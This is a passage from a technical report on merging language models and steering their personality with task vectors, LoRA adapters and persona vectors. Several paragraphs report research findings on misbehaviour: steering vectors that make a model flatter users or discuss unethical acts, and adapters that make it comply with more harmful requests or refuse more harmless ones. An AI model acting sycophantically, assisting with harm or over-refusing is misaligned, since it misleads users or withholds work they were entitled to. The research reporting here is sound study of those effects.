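When the signals are unrelated, r is 0 and half the variance is lost. *REPAIR* (2022) calls this variance collapse and describes it in averaged image classifiers, even after the researchers matched the units. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) describes the effect as especially harmful in deep networks.

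The *REPAIR* method runs sample inputs through the merge and its parents, then corrects each unit in the merge:

corrected signal = m_parents + s_parents × (signal − m_merge) / s_merge

Here m is a unit's average signal, s is its standard deviation, and the parents' values are averaged across the parents. In *Harmony in Diversity* (2024), a plain average of separately trained image classifiers did no better than chance, but with the correction, the widest networks classified more than 70% of images correctly.

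*Vanishing Feature* (2024) traces the lost variance to the part of the signal that depends on the input. The remaining signal is closer to a constant, so the network responds less to its input. The toy network near the start of this report is the extreme case, since it gave 0 for every input after averaging. Rescaling can't repair it because no signal is left to enlarge.

Merging fine-tunes of one base should reduce variance much less, because their units still have nearly the same functions. At a correlation of 0.98, averaging removes only 1% of the variance. Language models also rescale their signals between layers, which corrects some of the overall shrinkage but not the balance between individual units. Variance collapse is therefore unlikely to explain a dull role-play merge unless its parents are very far apart. A maker can check by running the same page of fiction through the merge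 and its parents and comparing the spread of the signals in each layer.

### Why scores and impressions can mislead

Many public benchmarks ask multiple-choice questions, which a broken merge can still answer. Lee and colleagues tested a cruder version of PRISM that kept the same few changes but didn't shrink them. It scored 19.2 points lower than PRISM on maths problems and up to 28.6 lower on a coding test, both of which require written answers, but only 1.4 points lower on average across five multiple-choice tests. Hitit and colleagues ran their sixteen benchmarks without chat templates, so their scores wouldn't show whether a merge can end its turn.

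One written test can also miss a failure that another finds. In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) merged a Mistral instruct model with a maths model. One version still solved 35% of school maths problems but followed instructions so badly that the researchers gave it no safety scores. A Llama merge had normal safety scores but no maths scores, because it no longer gave structured answers.

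Marking the same answers under two rules reveals such damage. *QAM* (2026), which merges checkpoints from a single training run, marks maths answers under a strict format rule and a looser one. A poor merge scored 12.3% under the loose rule and 6.7% under the strict one, while a better merge scored 38.8% and 37.8%. The poor merge's larger gap shows that it often reached the right answer but formatted it wrongly.

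Choosing the best of many merges inflates its score. Suppose a maker tests 20 equally good merges on 250 questions, and each would get half right in the long run. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. If the errors were independent, the best score would on average be almost 6 points too high. Similar merges tend to get the same questions wrong, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Testing the winner on new questions avoids the problem, as Ng did after searching for layers to repeat. *QAM* also warns that its best scores for each task were picked afterwards and don't all come from one merge.

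Whether a merge looks like an improvement also depends on the model it is compared with. Hitit and colleagues used task arithmetic to merge fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B. Every merge with six or more parents beat the base model, but none beat the strongest of the twelve fine-tunes they had collected, so that fine-tune was the better choice for anyone who only wanted the highest score.

A merge may also have an unfair advantage on a test because one of its parents memorised the answers. Ng says that some models on Hugging Face's leaderboard had trained on the test questions. Rahamim and colleagues found in experiments that single facts learned by a parent can survive merging, so memorised answers presumably can too, without the merge's maker knowing. It is unclear how much this has raised the scores of actual merges. The best protection is to use questions written after all the parents were released.

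Selection also affects makers' own impressions. They usually know which model they are reading, have adjusted the prompts and sampler to suit it, and may remember its best replies.

### A fair comparison

A fair test gives the merge and its rivals the same prompts, none of which the maker used while adjusting the recipe. Each rival answers a different question:

| Rival | What a clear win for the merge would suggest |
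|---|---|
| The base model | Adding the parents' changes was useful |
| Each parent | Blending was better than choosing one parent |
| The best parent with a suitable system prompt | The merge offers something that written instructions don't |
| A plain average of the same parents | The more elaborate recipe helped |

A parent model with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) is often the hardest baseline for a merge to beat, as it was on Sun and colleagues' questionnaire for five traits at once. A hobbyist should spend as much time improving the prompt as adjusting the merge.

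All the models should use the same template and sampler. If a parent learned another template, it should also be tested with that one, because the wrong template could make it look worse than it is. Prompt style can change results greatly. Lee and colleagues' task arithmetic merge solved 13.4% of one set of coding problems with one style of prompt and testing software and none with another, while PRISM's result rose from 51.2% to 65.9%.

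Each model should answer every prompt several times with different random seeds. Sun and colleagues repeated their experiments five times. Readers then compare pairs of replies in random order, without knowing which model wrote them, and judge coherence separately from style. With 100 independent comparisons, votes between two equally good models can easily split 60 to 40, so a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better. Replies to the same prompt aren't fully independent, so adding prompts is more useful than adding repeats.

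It takes a long conversation to test whether a character forgets its own history. The maker can write the user's messages in advance and send the same ones to every model. Readers can then check the transcripts at, say, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 tokens for contradictions, repeated phrases and places where the model writes the user's lines.

Early mistakes can make later replies worse, so it also helps to give every model the same prewritten conversation and ask only for the next reply. If the merge does well on this test but badly in its own conversations, its small errors are probably building up. If it also fails this test and its parents don't, merging has probably weakened its ability to use a long text.

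## Whether merging shows that character is a direction in weight space

Subtracting one checkpoint from another of the same shape always gives a direction in weight space, a fixed pattern of changes that someone can add in larger or smaller amounts. This holds whether the second checkpoint is a sarcastic version of a polite assistant or a copy of that assistant with half its weights scrambled. A maker who raises a merge weight and sees the narrator get warmer is moving the model along such a direction, but the direction's existence doesn't by itself show that warmth, or any other part of character, is a direction in weight space.

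Finding a merged model that scores halfway between its parents is also weak evidence that character is a direction in weight space. If a base model averages 2 for warmth over many replies and a fine-tune averages 4, some blend on the line between them must average 3, because the average changes continuously with the model's weights. That blend might still be useless, or the score might rise from 2 to 4 within a tiny range of merge weights.

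Three stronger claims are worth testing. Graded control means that moving along the direction changes a trait smoothly while the model stays coherent. Separability means that a maker can set one trait without changing the others. Location means that the direction contains the character, rather than selecting one the base model can already produce. A radio's tuning dial gives fine control over what the listener hears without containing the music, so location needs evidence beyond graded control.

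### Graded control

This claim has the best support. In Sun and colleagues' single-trait merges, questionnaire scores rose smoothly with the merge weight, though Chen and Pan got much weaker results with a different model and questionnaire.

In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) add evidence from LoRA adapters. For each Big Five trait, they trained one adapter to raise it and one to lower it, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Scaling up an adapter's weight changes strengthened its effect on the trait, and multiplying them by −1 reversed the effect. They also gave Gemma-3-27B puzzles with no solution, and its replies became increasingly desperate ("STOP THIS NIGHTMARE"). Inverting the adapter that raised Neuroticism had a similar effect to adding the one that lowered it.

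Baines and colleagues got this reversal from the same Llama model that Sun and colleagues had used without success, so the failure can't be a general fact about how the model stores character. The training data probably explains the difference. Sun and colleagues used dialogues that each showed one personality, while Baines and colleagues began with pairs of replies from the same teacher model, one preferred and one rejected, so much of what the replies had in common could cancel out. For every trait, Baines and colleagues' raising and lowering adapters had negative cosine similarity, whereas Sun and colleagues' high and low vectors overlapped.

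Some smoothness is to be expected of any task vector, whatever it was trained for. For a small merge weight λ, a model's output f for input x is approximately

f(x; θ_base + λτ) ≈ f(x; θ_base) + λ × (τ · ∇f(x))

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. The dot product multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the task vector and adds up the results. Doubling a small λ therefore doubles the effect, whether on warmth or anything else.

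At the strengths people use in merges, this approximation is no longer enough. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested it on CLIP, a family of image models pre-trained on pictures and captions. Adding eight task vectors to the smallest model gave an average accuracy of 71.4%. When they replaced the model with its straight-line approximation, the same vectors gave 57.1%. The formula alone therefore doesn't guarantee smooth control at full strength, so observing it is a real finding.

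Baines and colleagues combined five adapters of roughly equal size and found that scores on academic questions became much more likely to fall once the merge weights added up to more than about 2. Sun and colleagues had earlier put the limit for five traits at the same total. Larger models appeared to tolerate stronger changes.

### Why task vectors can be added, and why traits are a hard case

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain the success of task arithmetic by a property they call weight disentanglement. Suppose each task t has its own set of inputs, D_t, and none of these sets overlap. The model is disentangled if

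f(x; θ_base + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ_base + αₜτₜ) for x in D_t

and if it behaves like the base on inputs that belong to no task. A merge of a maths parent and a poetry parent would then treat a maths problem as though its maker had added only the maths vector.

To measure how close a real model comes to having this property, the researchers counted how often the merged model's answer differed from that of a model with only the relevant task vector. For CLIP, the answers rarely differed at small merge weights and differed more often at weights above 1. The property also depends on pre-training. Fine-tuning the smallest network from random weights gave 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but adding those task vectors together gave only 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network.

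In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that disentanglement describes the desired result more than its cause. They propose that it arises when a model uses different internal features for different tasks, and prove that this is enough to produce disentanglement if the straight-line approximation holds. They also acknowledge that real tasks often share features, in which case disentanglement is not guaranteed.

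Personality traits are about the worst case for weight disentanglement, because they have no separate inputs. Recognising cars and recognising handwritten digits involve different images, but almost any message to a chatbot calls for some degree of warmth, talkativeness and curiosity at once. The theory can help explain why a maths parent and a role-play parent combine well, but it gives little reason to expect the same of a warm parent and a talkative one.

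The approximation above also shows why task vectors at right angles can still interfere. Parent B's effect on one of parent A's prompts is τ_B · ∇f(x), which depends on the angle between B's task vector and the gradient on that prompt, not on the angle between the two task vectors. If a model has two weights and its output rises by 1 for each unit added to either, the task vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both raise the output by 1, even though they are at right angles. This fits the Gemma study, in which the model lost its ability to rate prompts although the two task vectors were almost at right angles.

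Results with several traits are mixed. Sun and colleagues' trait vectors overlapped, and they had weaker control over five traits at once, which is evidence against separability. Baines and colleagues did better with two traits. When they combined an adapter that lowered Conscientiousness with one that raised Extraversion, each trait ended up close to where its own adapter had put it alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

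Their adapters also changed how readily Llama refused requests. Lowering Agreeableness made it comply with more harmful requests. Raising Agreeableness made it harder to trick into harmful answers, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Adding a second adapter that raised Conscientiousness kept most of the resistance to tricks with few extra refusals. Adding a disagreeable villain to a merge may make the merged model comply with more harmful requests.

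Baines and colleagues trained a control adapter with instructions not to vary any of the five traits. It still changed how often Llama wrongly apologised when a user disputed a correct answer, almost as much as the adapter for raising Agreeableness did. They then looked for a component that set all ten trait adapters apart from the unmodified model, and tried to remove this side effect by shifting the adapters along it, but this also removed the adapters' traits.

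### Persona vectors

Researchers also look for character in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading or writing. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a widely used method, persona vectors, in 2025. It needs only the name and description of a trait. A program generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, then compares the model's activations during the two sets of replies:

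v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The calculation gives one vector for each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, each is a list of 4,096 numbers. To steer the model, a researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations at a chosen layer while the model writes:

a_steered = a + αv

Chen and colleagues found that adding the vector for "evil" made a model talk about unethical acts, and adding the vector for sycophancy made it flatter the user. The vectors therefore influence behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

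Persona vectors also connect activations to fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that brought out evil, sycophancy or invented facts, and measured how far the average activations moved along each persona vector. This movement correlated strongly with the change in the trait. They could also predict the change before training by measuring how far the replies in the training data differed from the model's own replies along the vector.

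In another experiment, they added the vector for an unwanted trait during training and removed it afterwards. The finished model picked up less of the trait than it would have without the vector. They think the vector already supplied the shift that training would otherwise have produced, so the weights changed less. If that is right, fine-tuning normally changes character at least partly by producing such shifts.

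People who merge models could use the same measurement to compare a merge with its parents along a persona vector, such as one for sarcasm. This would show how much of a parent's internal shift survived, although readers would still have to judge the writing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, suggests steering as a way to correct unwanted changes left by fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that steering against a trait after training worked but made the model less capable.

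### How a weight change becomes an activation shift

A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If a merge adds ΔW to the matrix, the result is

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

The last term is the activation shift. Unlike a persona vector, which adds the same αv every time, the shift depends on the input.

The simplest case is a LoRA adapter with a rank of 1, whose matrices are a single column b and a single row a. It shifts the activations by

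ΔWx = (a · x)b

The shift is always along b, and the input determines its size. If a · x is 2 when the model writes dialogue and 0 when it writes code, the adapter changes the dialogue but not the code. If a · x hardly varies, the adapter acts much like a persona vector. Baines and colleagues found that their trait adapters still worked well when reduced to rank 1. Shifts this simple may therefore account for much of a trait, although each adapter applies one at each of many matrices.

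A direction in weight space is still different from a direction in activation space. A maker could turn a persona vector into a weight change by storing it as a constant that the layer always adds, but most weight changes can't be turned into one persona vector because their effect varies with the input.

Many weight changes can also produce the same shift. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, requiring a particular shift for one input sets only 4,096 conditions on 16.8 million numbers. persona-shattering-lasr's *20Feb-n-plus*, a model card on Hugging Face, compares four adapters, apparently trained to raise Neuroticism, that differ only in their random seed. Their average cosine similarity is about 0.12, so they are nearly at right angles.

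LoRA may cause part of this difference, because each run starts from a different random matrix, and small random matrices barely overlap. But if the four adapters make the model behave alike, Neuroticism has at least four directions rather than one, and more seeds would presumably give more. A low similarity between two role-play parents therefore doesn't prove that their characters differ.

### Blending and separating personas in activations

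Pai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BILLY*, tried the activation equivalent of a merge, which leaves the weights unchanged. They extracted persona vectors for roles such as a creative professional and an environmentalist, averaged them, and added the average to the layer 20 activations of three instruct models with α = 2.

When prompted to redesign a hospital, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated "Community Gardens" with the environmentalist vector. With the creative vector, it generated a "Bioluminous Biome" of radiant forests and glowing orbs. With both, it generated "Fractal Forests", gardens growing inside glass domes. One persona seems to have supplied the subject and the other the style. Many people who merge an instruct model with a role-play model want this combination.

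The blend moved the model's activations along both persona vectors, but less far along the creative one than the creative vector alone did. This is expected, because averaging two vectors halves each. Yet the blend's answers scored higher for originality than those produced with the creative vector alone, so activations can combine predictably without the behaviour doing so.

Part of the benefit may come from the creative professional persona, since every blend that included it scored very well and using more than three personas brought no significant further gain. A language model did most of the scoring. Its originality scores correlated at 0.66 with those of human judges, who also preferred BILLY to an ordinary prompt in a small test.

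Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, directly tested whether traits can be separated. They extracted a direction for each Big Five trait from labelled high and low examples, steered two instruct models up and down along each direction, and had GPT-4o-mini score all five traits from 1 to 5. They then repeated the test after making the five directions exactly orthogonal. For Llama-3-8B, the table shows the score when steered up minus the score when steered down.

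| Trait steered | Change in that trait | Largest side effect | Change, orthogonal directions | Largest side effect, orthogonal directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | Neuroticism −3.5 | 2.9 | Neuroticism −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | Neuroticism −2.9 | 2.9 | Agreeableness +2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | Neuroticism −3.1 | 3.0 | Neuroticism −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | Conscientiousness +2.8 | 3.7 | Neuroticism −3.1 |
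| Neuroticism | 3.1 | Agreeableness −3.1 | 3.2 | Agreeableness −3.1 |

The largest side effect of the original directions equalled the intended change on average. Making the directions orthogonal reduced this side effect only from 3.08 to 2.86 points. In the other model, Ministral-8B, it fell from 2.62 to 2.24. The orthogonal directions also seem to have made the writing less fluent, although the figures for comparison come from the researchers' earlier paper.

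Orthogonal directions fail here for the same reason as orthogonal task vectors. The researchers removed the overlap where they added the directions, but later layers still turned the result into words. If the Extraversion and Agreeableness directions both cause those layers to produce friendlier sentences, either one will make the model sound more outgoing and more agreeable. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that models learn such links from correlations in their training data, and that steering moves the model along a broad social axis.

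The scoring may exaggerate the problem. One model judged all five traits, and it could have scored any cheerful reply as low in Neuroticism. The table also shows only the largest of four side effects. Still, two traits may affect each other even if their vectors are independent.

Other researchers are more optimistic. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that trait vectors in activations can be scaled, added and subtracted, and that they scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning. However, a model can express a requested trait well even if its other four traits change too. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, found that adding several vectors together failed because they interfered with each other. They got better control by finding each new direction after applying the earlier ones.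 This is useful in practice, but it means the right direction for one trait depends on which others have already been applied.

### Whether the direction contains the character

The case for locating a trait in weight space is that the trait moves with the task vector. Sun and colleagues moved Extraversion from an English fine-tune into Korean and Chinese models. Baines and colleagues blended Llama's instruct model back towards its base and found that their adapters still worked when only a quarter of the instruct training remained, so the adapters don't need a fully trained assistant. Over conversations of 15 turns, they also found that a system prompt lowered Openness at first but the effect faded, whereas an adapter kept it low throughout. If a file of weight changes can move a trait between models and keep it there, it seems natural to say that the trait is in the file.

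But a prompt such as "You are a grumpy innkeeper" also works in many models, even though it doesn't contain everything the innkeeper goes on to say. The model supplies details such as the complaints about muddy boots. According to the rival view, a task vector works like a more durable prompt, and merging only changes how readily the model uses characters it learned in pre-training.

The small size of persona vectors is a strong argument that nearly everything that makes up a character comes from the rest of the model. A vector of 4,096 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes in a 16-bit format, roughly as much as two or three pages of text. That is too little to hold a character's vocabulary, opinions and sense of humour, yet *PERSONA* reports that such vectors nearly match fine-tuning.

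Fine-tuning can also bring out characters that are missing from its training data. Chen and colleagues trained a model on wrong answers to maths problems, and it began to show evil and sycophantic behaviour, although the problems didn't teach it how an evil character talks. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) derived trait directions from questionnaire items and found that the directions also separated adjectives describing opposite ends of each trait. The model evidently represented the traits before anyone steered it.

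In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed a model's behaviour by setting some of its weights to zero. They ran examples of a persona through the model and kept only the weights that mattered most for it. For opposite personas, they favoured weights that told the two apart. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the intended answer on three tests of behaviour.

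| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Recognising hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 45.5% | 47.5% | 63.5% |
| Switching off weights | 60.5% | 66.0% | 96.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.5% | 71.5% | 98.5% |

Ye and colleagues show that a persona can emerge from deleting weights, without any weight taking a new non-zero value. Their conclusion that the personas were already in the weights goes a little too far, because deleting weights is also a weight change, and the choice of which to delete carries information from the examples. Fine-tuning still scored higher on all three tests, and some personality types didn't separate at all.

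Two earlier findings support the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues found that a base model given a personality prompt had activations much like those of a fine-tune with that personality, although Ng found similarities almost as high between sentences on different topics in another model. Ng's cowboy-obsessed variant is more striking because its personality changed when some layers ran twice, although its weights stayed the same, so no task vector could account for the change.

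*The Steerable Self*, which compared ways of steering Big Five traits in small Llama models, gives further evidence against the idea that a trait is stored in a direction. Adding a direction raised and lowered traits fairly consistently, but deleting it from the activations didn't work reliably. If a trait were stored in that direction, deleting the direction should have removed the trait.

For common traits such as warmth or shyness, then, the evidence favours selection. It doesn't rule out location for other material, because fine-tuning can also add information the base model lacked. Rahamim and colleagues' adapters corrected factual answers the base had got wrong, and a role-play parent might contain invented place names, a catchphrase or a dialect. A single task vector can therefore select a temperament the base already has and also add new material.

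### An experiment that could separate the two views

Baines and colleagues came close to a suitable test when they trained adapters for a model that had read only text from before 1930. If fine-tuning only selects among characters the model has already learned, such a model should learn a character from a 1920s novel much more easily than an internet troll. But they tried only the Big Five traits, which people wrote about long before 1930, and they had to rewrite the training material in the language of the period. Some adapters clearly worked and others didn't, so the result fits either view.

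A cleaner test would use one modern base model and two new parents, trained on equal amounts of text. One parent would learn a familiar character, such as the grumpy innkeeper. The other would learn a character assembled at random, with 300 made-up idioms and arbitrary rules about when to use them, so that the base couldn't have met it before. The researchers would then try to get each character from the unmodified base, using the best short description they could write and, separately, a single persona vector. For each attempt they would calculate

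recovered share = (steered base's score − base's score) ÷ (parent's score − base's score)

A share near 1 would mean that the base model could already produce the character and only had to be steered toward it, while a share near 0 would mean that the parent's weight changes had added most of it. The random character should score near 0, which would confirm that the test can detect new material. Researchers could apply the same test to real role-play parents. Scores close to the innkeeper's would mean that their task vectors mostly bring out what the base model could already produce, and scores close to the random character's would mean that the vectors contain much of the character.

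The last step would be to merge each parent separately into the same instruct model at half strength. If character survives merging as the corrected facts did in Rahamim and colleagues' experiments, the innkeeper should keep grumbling after the merge, while the random character should lose most of its idioms.
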